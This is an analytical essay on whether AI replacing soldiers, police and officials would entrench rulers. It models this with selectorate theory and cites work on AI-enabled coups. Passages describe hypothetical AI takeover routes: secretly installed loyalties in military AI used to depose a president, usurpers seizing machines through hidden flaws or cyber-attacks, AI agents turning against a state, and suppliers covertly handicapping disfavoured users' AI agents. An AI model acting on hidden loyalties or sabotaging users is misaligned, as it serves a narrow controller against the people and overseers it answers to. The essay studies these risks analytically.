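Challengers are probably more credible than the formula q = W/S implies, but in the example a modest gain in credibility helps them little. Even if a challenger's backers had a 90 percent chance of a lasting place in his coalition, the incumbent would spend only 526 of her 1,000. At 99 percent she would spend 917. An incumbent therefore has little to fear from an unknown colonel, or even from one with a few friends in the cabinet. But she could lose most of her advantage against a deputy whom her supporters have known for 20 years, if a party council could remove him for breaking his word.

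## Whether AI that replaces a ruler's supporters would entrench incumbents

Everything so far assumes that a ruler needs people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that AI could change this. Even dictators rely on supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can desert or overthrow them. A dictator whose army and police were obedient drones and robots would no longer face that danger. The argument has four premises:

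1. Rulers need people to fight, police and administer for them.
2. AI could do this work and obey one person.
3. A ruler with such AI would have a smaller winning coalition to satisfy.
4. A ruler with a smaller winning coalition is harder to remove.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *The Logic of Political Survival* only for the point that dictators depend on supporters who may desert, and not for its account of challengers' promises, which explains much of why a small coalition makes a ruler safe in selectorate theory.

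Other writers argue more generally from rulers' dependence on people. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that soldiers, civil servants and workers each hold some power because rulers need them. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. Even a coup leader who began with human help could later replace his closest allies with AI.

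Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes and work as soldiers and officials. They compare a state run by AI to one funded by oil, which can neglect most taxpayers while it buys the loyalty of elites and the military. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Drago and Laine, warns that power may come to depend entirely on land, capital, resources and control of AI. It cites an ancient precedent in which bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm mass infantry, and power spread out again.

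These arguments are mainly about whether a state needs its population, not whether anyone can remove its ruler. An oil state can ignore its taxpayers and still have palace coups, and the charioteers could turn on their king.

In late 2026 the second premise was still a forecast. Governments used AI for surveillance and in weapons, but none was known to have replaced its soldiers, police or officials with it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) cites evidence that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these help quell it. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) says automated weapons were already in use in Gaza, but thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term. Partial automation could still matter. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup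 when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The third premise needs a qualification. If AI replaces 50,000 soldiers but the same ten generals command the machines, the ruler still needs the generals, so W has not changed. W falls only if the machines take orders directly from the ruler, not through the generals, because a general who doesn't command the machines has no force to offer a challenger.

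### What a smaller coalition saves

The spending formula derived earlier offers a way to test the fourth premise. The calculations that follow are inferences from that simplified model, and none of the writers on AI makes them. With a budget (R) of 1,000 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, an incumbent spends

m = 100 / (1 − 0.9 × W/S)

With 10 supporters from a selectorate of 100, the ruler must pay them about 110 in total per round to keep them loyal. If AI does the work of eight of them and she needs only two, the total falls to about 102. The saving is small because a defector already had a 90 percent chance of later being excluded from the challenger's coalition, and raising that to 98 percent hardly changes his decision. Each of the two remaining supporters now gets 51, up from 11, because a challenger who also needs only two supporters can offer each of them 500.

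The selectorate may also shrink. If only four people have the training and access to direct the machines, and a ruler needs two of them, a defector has an even chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition. The incumbent then has to spend about 182, so automation has made loyalty more expensive.

An elected leader would gain much more from such AI than an established dictator would. Suppose she needs the support of half the selectorate, and public goods make up four-fifths of what her supporters get. To match a challenger's offer worth 100, she has to give each supporter benefits worth about 53 per round. If AI let her ignore elections and rule with 10 supporters out of 100, and she rewarded them only with private goods, she could match the same offer by giving each supporter benefits worth 11 per round.

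A small coalition can also help a dictator in a crisis. If every supporter needs another 100 to stay loyal, ten supporters need 1,000, more than the 890 she keeps in a normal round, while two need only 200. This advantage comes from having fewer people to pay and would exist even if challengers kept their promises.

### When nobody is left to defect

If AI replaces the last supporter, the formula no longer applies, because it gives spending of 100 when W is zero even though the ruler has no supporters who could be paid or defect.

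A ruler who had replaced her supporters with AI might be very hard to remove, but challenger credibility would have nothing to do with it. Loyal supporters could bring a ruler down but choose not to, while supporters she no longer needs can't bring her down whatever they choose. A better offer, or a party council that made the challenger's promise believable, might win over loyal supporters, but neither would threaten a ruler who needed nobody's support.

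Human supporters may desert a dying ruler because he will not be around to reward them, but machines that do not work for future rewards would have no such reason to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. That might preserve the regime's values after its founder's death, but somebody else would still have to take control of the machines.

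### Getting rid of the last supporters

Getting to that point could be dangerous for the ruler. Suppose she still needs all ten supporters this round, and they learn that she will replace them with AI in the next. They would lose no future rewards by deserting her, so they compare what she pays now with the 100 that the challenger offers each of them. If they expect him to automate too, she has to match his offer, which takes her whole budget of 1,000.

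If the challenger has no such AI, a defector also has a one-in-ten chance of a lasting place under him. His offer is then worth about 110 to each supporter, so the ruler would need about 1,099 to keep all ten, which is more than one round's budget. She would have to draw on savings, hide her plans or replace people so gradually that the rest did not expect to be next.

Gradual replacement may not look like a purge. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Commanders who would resist being replaced might accept the robots as a defence against a foreign enemy.

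### Challengers with AI of their own

Selectorate theory gives W the same value for the incumbent and the challenger, but AI might let one of them manage with fewer people than the other. To see how much this matters, suppose a defector expects nothing from the challenger after the first round. A challenger who needs k backers can offer each of them R/k. An incumbent who needs n supporters must then give each one (1 − δ)R/k per round, so she spends

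m = (n/k) × (1 − δ)R

| Supporters the incumbent needs | Backers the challenger needs | Incumbent spends per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

If both the incumbent and the challenger need fewer supporters, the incumbent's costs stay the same. If only the incumbent needs fewer, her costs fall by four-fifths. If only the challenger needs fewer, he can concentrate his money on one or two well-placed defectors, and the incumbent may have to spend everything she has. In this model, AI therefore protects an incumbent who has it when her rivals do not.

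A challenger who needs no human help has no transition coalition and no promises to make. The credibility problem therefore does not protect the incumbent, and the side with the stronger machines wins.

Writers disagree about how widely AI will spread. Von Knebel notes a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. Carvalho thinks that cheap AI would spread power among countries and small organisations, though governments might restrict it on security grounds. Forethought expects a few actors to control the most powerful systems as development costs rise and AI speeds up AI research. This concentration would help an incumbent only if she controlled those systems. In one Forethought scenario, the head of a government AI project secretly makes the military's machines loyal to himself and uses them to depose the president.

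### Whether the machines stay obedient

A usurper who captures a human army needs time to learn which officers he can trust, as in the life-cycle model of Melnick and colleagues. AI systems might obey a usurper as soon as he took control of them. He could gain control through a hidden flaw, a cyber-attack or an insider's instructions, all of which MacAskill and Moorhouse mention as dangers of an automated army. An incumbent could then fall more suddenly than before, and the usurper would be secure from his first day in power. AI would therefore entrench whoever controlled the systems, even if a previous ruler had bought them.

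The incumbent could protect herself by requiring several officials to approve any change in command. But a challenger could then try to win over those officials, so the incumbent would have to keep them loyal and would again have a human coalition, though perhaps a very small one. She could instead have the machines obey her alone, but then an attacker would need to defeat only one safeguard.

Some doubt that AI would obey a ruler. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because hackers can reach AI systems from abroad. Veitch adds that a state can't imprison or frighten an AI agent that turns against it, and that the agent has no real loyalty to the nation or the party. Veitch also expects AI to leave many citizens unemployed and resentful.

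Punishment and patriotism matter because people do not always obey. A machine that reliably followed orders would need neither, so this part of Veitch's case depends on his further claim that no regime can predict or control how autonomous AI will develop. If he is right, the second premise fails. His point about unemployed citizens does not depend on machines disobeying. Kulveit and colleagues expect advanced AI to predict and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous, but a ruler who had automated much of the economy and only part of the police would have more angry citizens and still need people to control them.

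### The people who run the machines

Even an obedient army of machines needs chips, electricity, repairs and software updates. The people who supply these could become the new winning coalition. Carvalho argues that if a few companies dominate AI, they could deny a country access to it, which would be equivalent to a national strike. They might also handicap the AI agents of people they disliked, and those people would find it hard to prove.

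Such people could be expensive to keep loyal. In the example of the ruler who needs two supporters, if one is an engineer whom any ruler would have to keep, he would not lose his place by defecting. She therefore has to match the challenger's offer of 500 in full, almost ten times the 51 she pays an easily replaced supporter. Replacing eight generals with machines would leave her worse off if it made her depend on one such engineer.

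*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) has a formal result on who keeps this kind of leverage, from a model in which humans bargain with AI over resources. In the model, θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of its output the AI could produce without human help. If the AI does not care about humans, and they can harm it only by withholding cooperation, it will give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources for that cooperation, because that is all it would lose without them. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement.

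In a computed example, a small elite controls what the AI depends on, such as computing power. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, members of this elite stay at least as well off as they were before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

The model has no ruler or challenger, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. On that reading, a ruler's last essential supporters would be the people who controlled something she could not get elsewhere. She could replace ordinary engineers as easily as members of a huge ruling party. She would therefore want several competing suppliers, more trained engineers than she needed, and eventually AI that could maintain itself. A sole foreign chip supplier would be harder to deal with, and selectorate theory has no obvious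 place for one, because every essential supporter in the theory comes from the selectorate.

### Promises that AI could enforce

AI could also help challengers by making their promises believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI may let people and countries make binding commitments that last indefinitely, for example through AI systems that enforce a treaty between two states. A challenger might use similar systems to guarantee his backers' places. The treasury's AI would keep paying them, and the army's AI would refuse any order to remove them. If they fully believed this, the retention probability (q) would rise to 1 and the incumbent would have to spend her whole budget.

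The incumbent would gain less from the same technology, because in the basic model her supporters already trust her. Real incumbents do purge people, so a binding promise not to would still help her. She could also guarantee pensions to supporters she planned to replace, which would make them less likely to defect beforehand, or have her machines punish defectors even after she had lost power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar commitment between countries, to retaliate against an attack even when doing so also hurts the retaliating country.

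Mohseni argues that a commitment device is most likely to work if the weaker side obtains the device while still holding leverage. A challenger's backers have leverage before he takes power, because he still needs them. But at that point the incumbent still controls the army and the treasury, and she has a strong reason to stop him from tampering with their AI. Unless he already has machines or money of his own to commit, his backers have to trust him to install the guarantee after he wins, when he no longer needs them.
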